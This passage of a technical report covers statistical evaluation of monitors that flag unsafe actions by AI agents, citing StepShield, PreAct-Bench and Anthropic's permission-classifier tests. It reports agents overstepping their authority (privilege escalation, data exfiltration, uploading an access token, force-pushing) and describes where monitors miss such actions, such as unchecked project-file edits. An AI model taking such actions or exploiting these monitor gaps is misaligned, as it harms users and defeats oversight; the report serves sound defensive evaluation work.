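Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, correct for this dependence on prevalence. If the test has prevalence π and the evaluator wants the result at a reference prevalence π₀, each false positive gets a weight:

Reweighted precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

For the example detector's balanced test and a reference prevalence of 0.1%, w is 999. Precision becomes 4,500 / (4,500 + 999 × 250), or 1.8%, as in the table. Using precision calculated this way in the sum above gives average precision at the reference prevalence.

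Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on credit-card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. They compared its results with those of the older approach, which discards cases at random, averaged over 1,000 runs. The results were very close, and the formula doesn't require repeated runs.

They also compared how different metrics ranked 30 models on each of roughly 600 datasets. Most of the datasets were fairly balanced, and on those the metrics mostly agreed, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.81 for every pair. On the four datasets where positives made up less than 1% of cases, many pairs of metrics had low correlations and often disagreed about the best model. Although four datasets is a small sample, the result suggests that the choice of metric matters most when positives are rare, as they are for agent detectors.

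The reference prevalence, π₀, also affects how models rank. Average precision calculated with π₀ set to 50% ranked models on the imbalanced datasets more like AUROC than like ordinary average precision. An evaluator interested in rare misuse should therefore choose a low π₀, even if it is only a guess.

Abbasi and colleagues use this reweighted measure, and their results include a case where the metrics disagree. AlignmentCheck on an open model is compared here with the plain statistical baseline:

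| | AlignmentCheck, open model | Statistical baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.830 |
| Average precision at 2% prevalence | 0.089 | 0.152 |
| Precision at 2% prevalence, threshold set to catch 80% of training attacks | 0.083 | 0.054 |

AlignmentCheck has a higher AUROC than the baseline and performs better at the chosen threshold, but its average precision is lower. This is probably because the baseline's few highest scores are more reliable, while AlignmentCheck does better further down the ranking. A team that can read only a handful of sessions a day might therefore prefer the baseline, but AlignmentCheck would be better for finding most of the attacks.

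### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that precision-recall plots are better than ROC plots when positives are rare. Their example uses two tests of 20 cases each, one with 10 positives and 10 negatives, the other with 5 positives and 15 negatives. In both, the classifier has 60% recall, a 40% false-positive rate and 60% accuracy, but its precision is 60% in the first test and 33% in the second. An ROC plot would show the same point for both tests, so a reader could easily miss that most of the alerts in the second are false.

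ROC and precision-recall plots contain the same information if the prevalence is known, because each point on one corresponds to a point on the other. The choice between them therefore affects only what readers notice. A false-positive rate of 5% looks small on an ROC plot, while a precision of 1.8% is hard to overlook on a precision-recall plot. This is a good reason to show precision, but a precision-recall plot from a balanced test would be just as misleading, since it would show a precision of 95%.

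McDermott and colleagues dispute a different claim, that AUPRC is better than AUROC for comparing models whenever positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make it. Of these, 167 gave no citation for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not contain it.

Their main argument concerns how much each metric improves when a model corrects a mistake. Take ten sessions ranked by score, with the two unsafe ones in second and ninth place. Correcting one mistake means swapping an unsafe session with the harmless one directly above it:

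| Ranks of the unsafe sessions | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 9 (original) | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1 and 9 (top mistake corrected) | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 2 and 8 (bottom mistake corrected) | 0.56 | 0.38 |

AUROC rises by the same amount for either correction, while average precision rises far more for the one at the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues prove that this holds in general, whatever the prevalence. They conclude that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which mistakes matter in the application, not on rarity alone.

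They recommend AUROC when nobody knows yet how a model will be used, and when misses are the main concern, as in early cancer screening. They argue that the threshold in such screening will be low, so corrections near the top of the ranking won't change which patients are missed. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not at issue, for example when choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests.

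When a hospital monitors an AI agent, a missed overdose can be as serious as a missed cancer, but if only 0.1% of sessions are unsafe, a low threshold would produce more false alarms than reviewers could check. They can review only the top-ranked sessions, which favours average precision at a realistic prevalence over AUROC. If the hospital knows how many alerts it can review, recall at that number is better than either, because it excludes thresholds the hospital would never use.

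McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups with a higher prevalence. In a simulation with a prevalence of 5% in one group and 1% in another, optimising for AUPRC mainly improved results for the first group, and in the more realistic version it made them worse for the second. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the effect was clearer where prevalences differed more. The formal proof assumes well-calibrated scores for the low-prevalence group and a very large gap in prevalence. A hospital could still have this problem if unsafe medication orders were much more common than improper record searches. The detector with the best AUPRC might miss many improper searches even though it detects unsafe orders well.

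The two papers are mostly compatible. Saito and Rehmsmeier show that a reader who sees only an ROC plot can overestimate how useful a detector's alerts will be. McDermott and colleagues show that low prevalence alone doesn't justify selecting a model by the area under the precision-recall curve, though they accept that the curve is useful for communicating results. The papers disagree about using that area to compare classifiers, which Saito and Rehmsmeier call effective.

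### Metrics of timing

Recall counts an alert that comes too late to prevent harm, such as after a patient has taken an overdose, the same as one that comes in time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that account for timing. Its benchmark marks the first step in each "rogue" trajectory that departs from the authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm.

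Call the first rogue step s_r and the step at which the detector raises its first alert s_d. The early-intervention rate is the share of detected rogue trajectories in which the alert comes at the rogue step or within k steps after it:

EIRₖ = (trajectories with s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + k) / (all detected rogue trajectories)

The standard setting is k = 3. An alert before the rogue step earns no credit, because the agent is still doing legitimate work.

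The early-intervention rate is the share of detected rogue sessions that are flagged in time, so a detector that finds one rogue session in a hundred and flags it immediately has a perfect rate. Multiplying the rate by recall corrects this by giving the share of all rogue sessions caught in time.

A related metric, the intervention gap, is the average of s_d − s_r. Early and late alerts cancel out, so a gap of zero can mean that every alert came at the right step or that half came five steps early and half five steps late. "Tokens saved" measures how much of the text in the rogue part of a trajectory comes from the alert onwards, as a proxy for the activity the alert could have prevented. It gives all text equal weight, even though one short command can delete a database.

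The full dataset has 9,429 trajectories of coding agents, which language models generated from 127 incident patterns. They cover six kinds of violation, including data theft, privilege escalation (gaining access rights without permission) and destructive actions. The main results come from a much smaller held-out set of 108 rogue and 108 harmless trajectories:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Early-intervention rate |
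|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 |

The rules find most rogue trajectories but flag them at more or less random moments. Picking a step at random would give a rate of 0.24. On average, the rules' first alert comes five steps before anything goes wrong. The results show that a recall of 86% can consist largely of false alarms that happen to fall in rogue trajectories. Felicia and colleagues conclude that rule-based monitors as a class are unsuitable for real-time oversight, but they tested only two rule-based detectors, which is too few to support that conclusion.

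A three-step window is lenient for some kinds of harm. On a larger set of 1,278 trajectories, the LLM judge's early-intervention rate was 0.34 with a window of one step, 0.59 with three and 0.91 with ten. If an agent sends a lethal order straight to the pharmacy, an alert one step later comes too late to stop it from being sent. For irreversible actions, only alerts at the rogue step should count, provided that the detector checks each action before it runs.

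Felicia and colleagues also report that 60% of the judge's alerts would be true "at realistic base rates". They assume a prevalence of 8.1%, the share of rogue trajectories they built into their own test set. They call this prevalence conservative because other benchmarks report higher failure rates, but some of those benchmarks deliberately ask agents to do harmful things. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same recall and false-positive rate give a precision of about 1.7%.

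The 5.6% false-positive rate is uncertain because it comes from six false alarms in 108 trajectories. Its 95% interval runs from about 2.6% to 11.6%, which would put precision between 0.8% and 3.5% at 0.1% prevalence. More worryingly, the same judge had a false-positive rate of 36.4% and a recall of 62% on the larger set. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to artificially hard harmless cases in that set. Those cases could explain the false alarms, but they do not obviously explain why the judge also missed many more rogue trajectories.

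OpenAI's o4-mini had one false alarm in the same 108 harmless trajectories and 88% recall. Its precision at 0.1% prevalence would be about 9%, five times that of GPT-4.1-mini. Felicia and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini for its recall and cost, which made more sense at 8.1% prevalence than it would at 0.1%.

### Predicting harm before it happens

StepShield counts an alert before the first harmful step as premature, whereas *PreAct-Bench* (2026) treats such an alert as the goal. Its 1,000 trajectories come in pairs, one ethical and one unethical, for the same task. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical action and must predict whether one will follow. In one example, a university agent publishes admission criteria, changes the weights in the scoring scheme and discusses how well applicants fit with faculty members. Each step looks normal on its own, but together they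 show the agent preparing to favour applicants with connections to particular professors.

The main metric is Prefix Foresight F1, or PFF(p), which is the F1 of a monitor that sees the first p% of the steps before the unethical action. With all of those steps, GPT-5.4 scores 0.815 and the open model Gemma3-27B scores 0.839. Human annotators averaged 0.907 on a sample, but this excludes annotators with an F1 below 0.3, so it is higher than the average for all annotators. Most models do much worse when they see fewer steps. On the academic trajectories, Qwen3-8B-Instruct falls from 0.849 to 0.184 when it sees only the first 40%.

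The results also show that F1 on a balanced test can hide indiscriminate flagging. A monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct scores exactly 0.667 in all five domains, so it probably flagged everything. It still ranks above GPT-4o, which scores 0.613. GPT-4o missed most of the unethical trajectories but raised no false alarms in four of the domains.

Precision changes the order again. *PreAct-Bench* recalculates it for a prevalence of 8%, an estimate based on malicious user queries that it acknowledges is only a proxy for misbehaviour by models:

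| Model | F1 on the balanced test | Miss rate | Precision at 8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 14% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 27% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 31% | 100% |

*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical trajectories and has at least 70% precision at this prevalence. None of the models in its main comparison meets both conditions overall, although GPT-5.4 does on the academic trajectories.

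At 0.1% prevalence, the precision of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct would fall from 89% to about 9%. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the test, so its calculated precision would stay at 100%, but the test included only about 500 ethical trajectories. With a sample that size, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 0.6%, which would mean a precision of about 10%. The trajectories are also synthetic and only 5 to 10 steps long, and none involve healthcare tasks.

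### Weighting recall by severity

Ordinary recall counts an improper look at a neighbour's test results and a fatal overdose as one case each. Severity-weighted recall gives each unsafe case a weight for the harm it could cause:

Severity-weighted recall = total weight of flagged unsafe cases / total weight of all unsafe cases

Suppose two detectors each miss 10 of 100 unsafe sessions, so both have 90% recall:

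| Severity | Unsafe sessions | Weight of each | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 80 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Serious | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Life-threatening | 5 | 100 | 0 | 5 |

The total weight is 730. Detector A misses 10 of that, so its weighted recall is 98.6%. Detector B misses 550, including every life-threatening session, so its weighted recall is 24.7%.

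The weights have a large effect on the result. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, detector B would score 77%, which might seem acceptable. Clinicians would surely disagree about how many minor breaches are as bad as one death, so someone has to choose the weights. The few most severe cases also dominate the estimate. With the original weights, one more or one fewer life-threatening miss changes the score by almost 14 percentage points.

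A weighted average can still hide the worst misses. Missing one life-threatening session lowers the score as much as missing ten serious ones, to 86.3% in either case. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting recall separately for each severity level, with the number of cases, as in "0 of 5 life-threatening sessions flagged". Such a result needs no weights and is hard to misread.

Averages over types of misuse can also hide differences between them. One detector that Felicia and colleagues tested, which enforces a list of constraints on the agent's behaviour, had an overall recall of 24% but found none of the cases of privilege escalation or resource hijacking (unauthorised use of computing power). Of the cases their LLM judge detected, it flagged 89% in time, but the share was 100% for supply-chain attacks and only 72% for privilege escalation. Each category has only about 18 rogue trajectories,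 so the percentages for individual categories are rough.

### The smallest useful set of figures

A reader can judge a detector from a short list of figures, all for the same threshold and the same unit, whether action or session:

- recall, with the number of unsafe cases, and separately for each level of severity or type of misuse
- the false-positive rate, with the number and kinds of harmless cases
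- precision and alerts per 1,000 sessions at a plausible prevalence, and at a much lower one if nobody knows the true value
- for a detector meant to prevent harm, the share of all unsafe cases that it flags in time

The evaluator should fix the threshold before looking at the test data. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC and reweighted average precision as well, which makes sense for researchers whose readers may choose other thresholds. An operator with a fixed threshold doesn't need them. F1 and MCC add no information, since readers can calculate them from recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence. Net benefit depends on how many false alarms a true alert is worth, which the evaluator usually can't decide for the operator.

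For the LLM judge in StepShield, the list would look like this:

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Recall | 95% (103 of 108 rogue trajectories) |
| False-positive rate | 5.6% (6 of 108 harmless trajectories) |
| Precision | 26% at 2% prevalence, 1.7% at 0.1% |
| Alerts per 1,000 trajectories | 74 at 2% prevalence, 57 at 0.1% |
| Flagged within three steps | 85% (92 of 108 rogue trajectories) |
| Weakest category for timing | Privilege escalation: 72% of detected cases flagged within three steps |

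Readers would also want the results from the larger set, where recall was 62% and the false-positive rate was 36.4%. A hospital would need to know how severe the five missed trajectories were, which none of these figures measures.

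## Estimating missed cases when few are known

The hospital in the earlier example can measure a detector's false-positive rate on its ordinary traffic. Nearly every action is harmless, so reviewers can take 10,000 actions from the log, read the hundred or so that the detector flagged and count the false alarms. To measure recall, they need unsafe actions, and a sample of 10,000 would contain only one on average. To collect 100, they would have to read a million actions, or ten months of traffic, and recognise every unsafe one.

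Evaluators therefore look for unsafe cases elsewhere. They can wait for real incidents, hire people to attack the system, generate attacks with a language model, or insert faults into runs that went well. The same detector's measured recall can differ several-fold depending on which source they use.

### Sources of test cases

Incident logs hold the most realistic cases because they come from real work. In Anthropic's log for its coding agent, one entry describes the agent uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and another describes it trying to migrate a live database. But a log holds only what someone noticed, and users of the agent approved 93% of its permission requests. When Anthropic later showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, only 13.6% refused it. A log that depends on people refusing bad actions could leave out most of them. The unnoticed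 incidents are probably subtler than the recorded ones, and a detector may miss them for the same reason. Recall measured on logged incidents is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Red-team exercises deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and stress tests give it requests that are hard to judge. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 128 requests that left the limits of its authority unclear, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similarly named jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and Anthropic's permission system let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0%. Of those misses, 51 were edits to project files, which the system's classifier never checks. Among the 91 unsafe actions it did check, the miss rate was 70.3%. These figures show where the system fails, but they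 don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. They say their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

Language models can generate thousands of synthetic attacks, which almost removes the problem of small numbers. However, if those attacks are variations on a few templates, they may test little more than the templates themselves.

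An evaluator can also insert a fault into a genuine trajectory, and so know exactly which step is wrong. Liu and colleagues did this to train TrajAD, and Ghafouri did it with clinical runs. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories to test Anthropic's classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic had already seen some of these attacks, which makes the result look better than it is. Among the attacks Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

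| Source | Realism | Usual number | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident log | High | Tens | Holds only what someone noticed |
| Red-team exercise or stress test | Varies | Tens to hundreds | Favours the weaknesses the testers looked for |
| Synthetic attacks | Often low | Hundreds to thousands | Repeats the generator's patterns |
| Inserted faults | Real surroundings, artificial fault | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Depends on which faults the evaluator chose |

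### Anthropic's evaluation of its classifier

Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation used both real and synthetic cases. The classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in two stages. Stage 1 gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. Stage 2 re-examines the actions stage 1 flagged and reasons in writing before deciding.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

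- 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, to measure false positives
- 52 real overeager actions, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it
- 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, such as pushing code to an untrusted server or hiding credentials in a web address, many of them disguised

| | False-positive rate, real calls | Miss rate, real overeager actions | Miss rate, synthetic attempts |
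|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 cuts the false alarms in 10,000 calls from about 850 to about 40, but it also approves roughly 11% of the overeager actions that stage 1 had caught. This trade-off is worthwhile when unsafe actions are rare, because at a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would rise from about 1% to about 17%.

The 17% corresponds to 9 misses in 52. The 6.6% does not correspond to any whole number of misses, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic does not explain the figure.

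The classifier missed real overeager actions three times as often as synthetic exfiltration. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, when a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), the classifier takes this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. That mistake is less likely when an agent tries to post credentials to an unknown website. The two sets therefore differ in the kind of misuse as well as in realism, so the gap between their miss rates does not isolate how much synthetic tests overstate a detector's performance. The two rates should still be reported separately, because pooling them would give a miss rate of 6.3%, which would reflect almost only the synthetic cases.

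Anthropic was testing its own product. It tuned stage 1 on the 52 real actions and used its test set of overeager actions to decide what the classifier should see. A detector usually does somewhat better on cases its developers tuned it on, so the miss rate on new cases could be higher than 17%. However, an outsider could hardly have collected these cases, because they come from employees' private sessions, and Anthropic did publish the less flattering number.

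### How much 52 cases can show

Even if the 52 actions were a random sample of all overeager actions, the miss rate would be uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error for a proportion p measured on n independent cases:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 9 misses in 52, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives an interval of 9% to 30%. In the hospital, this range corresponds to missing between one and three unsafe actions a month. The interval for the 1,000 synthetic attempts is much narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%. The two intervals do not overlap, so the gap between real and synthetic cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

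Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side of 17% would take about 217 cases. A hospital with 10 unsafe actions a month would need nearly two years to accumulate them, even if it found every one. The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for incidents that nobody noticed or for tuning on the test cases.

When a detector misses nothing in a test, the standard error formula gives zero, which is plainly wrong. A better approach is to ask how high the true miss rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If the miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

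Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of clean trials needed to put the limit below 10% (29), 1% (299) and 0.1% (2,995). With very few cases, the exact formula is safer than the approximation. A detector that catches all five life-threatening actions in a test could still have a 45% miss rate for such actions.

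Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches clean results from another direction, by calculating how far they should shift belief between two possible failure rates. With a higher rate p₁ and a lower rate p₀, the likelihood ratio after n clean trials is:

((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

When failures are rarer, a clean test of the same size is weaker evidence that a system has halved its failure rate. A run of 520 trials with no failures is 0.77 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it does little to show that the rate has halved. The same result is about 0.07 times as likely at 1% as at 0.5%, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate.

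### Repeated runs are not new cases

Both calculations assume that trials are independent, which is not true of many agent tests. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the classifier switched on. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the attacks' success rate below 0.42%.

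However, the ten runs of a scenario share the same task, tools and planted instructions, so a system that resists the attack once will probably resist it the next nine times. If the outcome never varied within a scenario, the extra runs would add no information, and the upper limit would be 3/72, or about 4%. By Kaur's calculation, 720 independent clean trials would favour a success rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 38 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 for 72 trials.

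The truth probably lies somewhere between. Survey statisticians use a formula for the effective number of cases, where k is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario:

Effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 would make the 720 attempts equivalent to about 131 independent ones. But nobody can estimate the correlation from 720 identical outcomes, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios rather than attempts.

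Where the outcomes do vary, Miller's clustered standard error handles the problem. With sᵢ꜀ for the score on case i in cluster c and s̄ for the average score:

Clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄)(sⱼ꜀ − s̄))

The sum covers all pairs of different cases in the same cluster, and it is large when cases in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, makes a similar correction by resampling whole clusters instead of single observations.

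Ji and colleagues also resampled whole prompts, and their interval of 73.8% to 87.4% is barely wider than one that treats every action as independent. Clustering does not always matter much, but an evaluator has to check whether it does. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether safety filters respect authorisation, at least makes checking possible by reporting that its 160 test inputs come from 40 scenarios and are not independent.

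Repeated runs are still useful for a detector whose answers vary. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of scenarios and a part from randomness within each scenario:

Variance = (variance between scenarios + variance within scenarios / K) / number of scenarios

Increasing K, the number of runs per scenario, shrinks only the second part of the variance. In one of Miller's examples, running each scenario ten times cut the total variance by 60%, and unlimited runs could cut it by no more than 67%. Reducing it further requires more scenarios.

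The Trajectory Labs result also provides very little evidence about the classifier's recall. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The test may provide good evidence about the safety of the whole product, though Willison (2026), a software developer who has long warned about prompt injection, wants more independent confirmation of that too.

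### Verification bias

A hospital can't measure its detector's recall from alerts alone, because they don't include the unsafe actions the detector missed. In the earlier example, reviewers would confirm 9 of the month's 1,009 alerts as unsafe. If they read nothing else, they would miss the tenth unsafe action and calculate a recall of 100% instead of 90%. This is an extreme form of verification bias, which arises when a test's result determines which cases get a definitive check.

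Medical researchers know the problem well, since doctors rarely order a biopsy after a normal scan. A review that *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites found the bias in 54% of 112 studies. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, illustrate it with 500 invented patients:

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimate for all patients |
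|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 missed cancers stand for about 50. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%. For a detector with A alerts and U unflagged actions, the correction is:

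Corrected recall = A × a / (A × a + U × u)

Here a is the unsafe share of reviewed alerts, and u is the unsafe share of reviewed unflagged actions. The method assumes that the reviewed cases in each group resemble the unreviewed ones.

Corrected recall also becomes erratic when reviewers find few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, corrected recall would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%. Finding one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

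The estimate is much less reliable for the hospital, where true recall is 90% but the method can only give 100% or 8%. One of the hospital's 98,991 unflagged actions a month is unsafe, and a random check of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. The other 99% of the time, reviewers find nothing and calculate a recall of 100%. If they do find it, the correction scales it up to 99 missed actions, which gives a recall of 8%.

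A check that finds no unsafe actions still gives an upper limit on the number missed. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged actions, or about 297, could still be unsafe. The hospital could then claim, with 95% confidence, only that its detector's recall is above 3%. To show that recall is at least about half, reviewers would have to read some 26,000 unflagged actions without finding an unsafe one.

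Checking every case does not solve the problem if the checks differ in quality. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that checking positive results more thoroughly than negative ones makes a test appear to have higher recall and fewer false positives than it really does. A hospital could easily make this mistake by having an investigator interview the clerk behind each alert while a language model skims the other cases.

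The bias can also affect comparisons between systems. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, they measure the pipeline's precision in each group, not the rate of harm. If the pipeline raised more false alarms on sessions with the classifier, or missed more of the harm in them, their percentage would fall without any gain in safety. The difference may well be real, particularly as it held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, but a random sample of unflagged sessions would have made the evidence much stronger.

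### Sampling by risk score

Reviewers can improve their chances by reading more of the unflagged actions that look risky, and then correcting for the uneven selection. They divide the unflagged actions into groups, or strata, by risk score and read a random sample from each. If group j has Nⱼ actions, and reviewers find mⱼ unsafe ones among the nⱼ they read, then:

Estimated missed cases = Σ Nⱼ × mⱼ / nⱼ

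Estimated recall = true positives / (true positives + estimated missed cases)

Suppose the hospital splits the unflagged actions into the 1,000 with the highest scores and the other 97,991, and reviewers read 500 from each group. If the missed action scored just below the alert threshold, it is in the high-scoring group, and reviewers have a 50% chance of finding it instead of 1%. If they find it, it counts as two missed actions because they read half of that group, and the estimated recall is 82%. That is reasonably close to the true recall, for the same amount of reading.

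But if the missed action scored low, reviewers have only a 0.5% chance of finding it. If they do, it counts as 196 missed actions and the estimated recall is 4%; otherwise the estimated recall is 100%. The estimated number of missed actions is correct in both situations when averaged over many repetitions. This is why *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) can argue that a poor score makes such sampling less efficient but not biased. The hospital, however, does the review once a month and would nearly always conclude that its detector misses nothing.

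Stratified sampling works well when the score is informative. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 cases from each of ten strata reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) applied the method to security rules that developers write for coding agents, with reviewers labelling 60 rules from each of three strata. Each label in the largest stratum represented about 63 rules. The classifier's estimated recall was 67% on one of the two questions, with an interval of 52% to 87%. It was 100% on the other, which means only that the sample contained no missed cases.

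Instead of sampling evenly within each stratum, reviewers can favour the riskier cases there too. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, estimate a classifier's overall error rate this way. With wⱼ for the share of all cases in stratum j, their formula is:

Estimated error rate = Σ wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) × Σ z × p/q

For each reviewed case, z is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right, p is the probability of drawing the case under even sampling, and q is the probability used instead. Each case has weight p/q, so a case ten times as likely to be drawn as under even sampling counts one-tenth as much. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits with an error rate of about 1%, this method was nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a small breast-cancer dataset, sampling by score without strata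 did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores did not match the errors. Adding strata fixed this, but Marsigli and Lopez de Haro acknowledge that a severe mismatch between scores and errors can cancel the benefit.

Such a mismatch is likely for misuse that looks ordinary, such as the clerk's search for a neighbour's test results, and a sample based on the detector's score will rarely include it. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) adds that many neural networks produce poorly calibrated scores, especially classifiers for rare categories. Ranking unflagged actions by information the detector does not use, such as whether the patient had an appointment in the clerk's department, would be better. Reviewers still have to read some low-ranked actions, because the formula fails if any action has no chance of selection.

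A random sample can also indicate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. If six kinds have each appeared exactly once in 3,000 sessions, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next session contains a new kind is 6/3,000, or 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit for this probability that remains valid no matter when the tester stops, and tests it on 4,961 coding-agent sessions. The approach still depends on reviewers recognising each failure.

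### Errors in the labels

Reviewers' mistakes distort estimates of missed cases most when nearly all the actions they read are harmless. Suppose the hospital's reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of harmless actions as unsafe. In a random check of 1,000 unflagged actions, they have a 63% chance of recording at least one false miss and a 1% chance of finding the one real miss. Even if they read all 98,991 unflagged actions, they would record about 99 false misses along with the real one and estimate the detector's recall at about 8%.

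The false-positive rate is much less sensitive to such labeling errors. If 10 of the 10,000 tool calls in Anthropic's sample were unsafe and Anthropic counted them all as harmless, the reported 0.4% would be off by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Raw agreement between reviewers is a poor measure of label quality, for the same reason that accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If two reviewers each mark 10 of 1,000 actions as unsafe, but only 5 of those actions are marked by both, they agree on 99% of all actions even though each disagrees with half of the other's unsafe labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, is about 0.5 in this example, where 1 is perfect agreement.

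Labels from different language models can differ even more. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) used Claude and GPT-4o to answer the same questions about 250 AI responses. On one question, Claude marked 20.0% of the responses as positive (about 50) and GPT-4o marked 3.2% (about 8). The paper attributes the low kappa to low base rates, but they cannot fully explain it, because the two sets of labels must differ on at least 42 responses. A recall estimate could therefore vary greatly depending on which model's labels it uses.

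Ji and colleagues used a language model to label their 253 actions, and a human who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. This much disagreement is tolerable where more than half of the actions are unsafe, and they report that it did not affect their main findings. If the model mislabeled the hospital's harmless actions at the same 12% rate, it would label about 12,000 of them unsafe each month, although only 10 actions a month are unsafe.

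Labels are especially uncertain when they depend on what a user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the label depended on whether the user had consented, and reasonable people could disagree about some of these cases. If other reviewers decided that three of the nine missed actions were authorised, the miss rate would fall from 17% to 12%. Human reviewers can find such judgements hard even in a benchmark, and *PreAct-Bench* excluded its weakest annotators from its human average.

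Two people can label each case independently without seeing the detector's verdict, as the annotators for *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* did. A hospital can also have a second reviewer check every supposed miss, because there will be few of them. But rechecking only the supposed misses removes false ones without finding real misses that the first reviewer overlooked, which pushes the recall estimate up. The second reviewer should therefore also get a random selection of the actions that the first labelled harmless, without knowing which are which.

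## Whether test results carry over to deployment

Converting a test result to another prevalence works only if the detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same in deployment. Both rates can change as soon as a detector meets new surroundings, and they can go on changing afterwards. In a hospital, the causes could include:

| Change | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | The agent gets a tool for booking vaccinations | The detector may flag every session that uses the tool, or none |
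| New tasks | Staff start using the agent for discharge letters | Longer sessions with more record searches look unusual |
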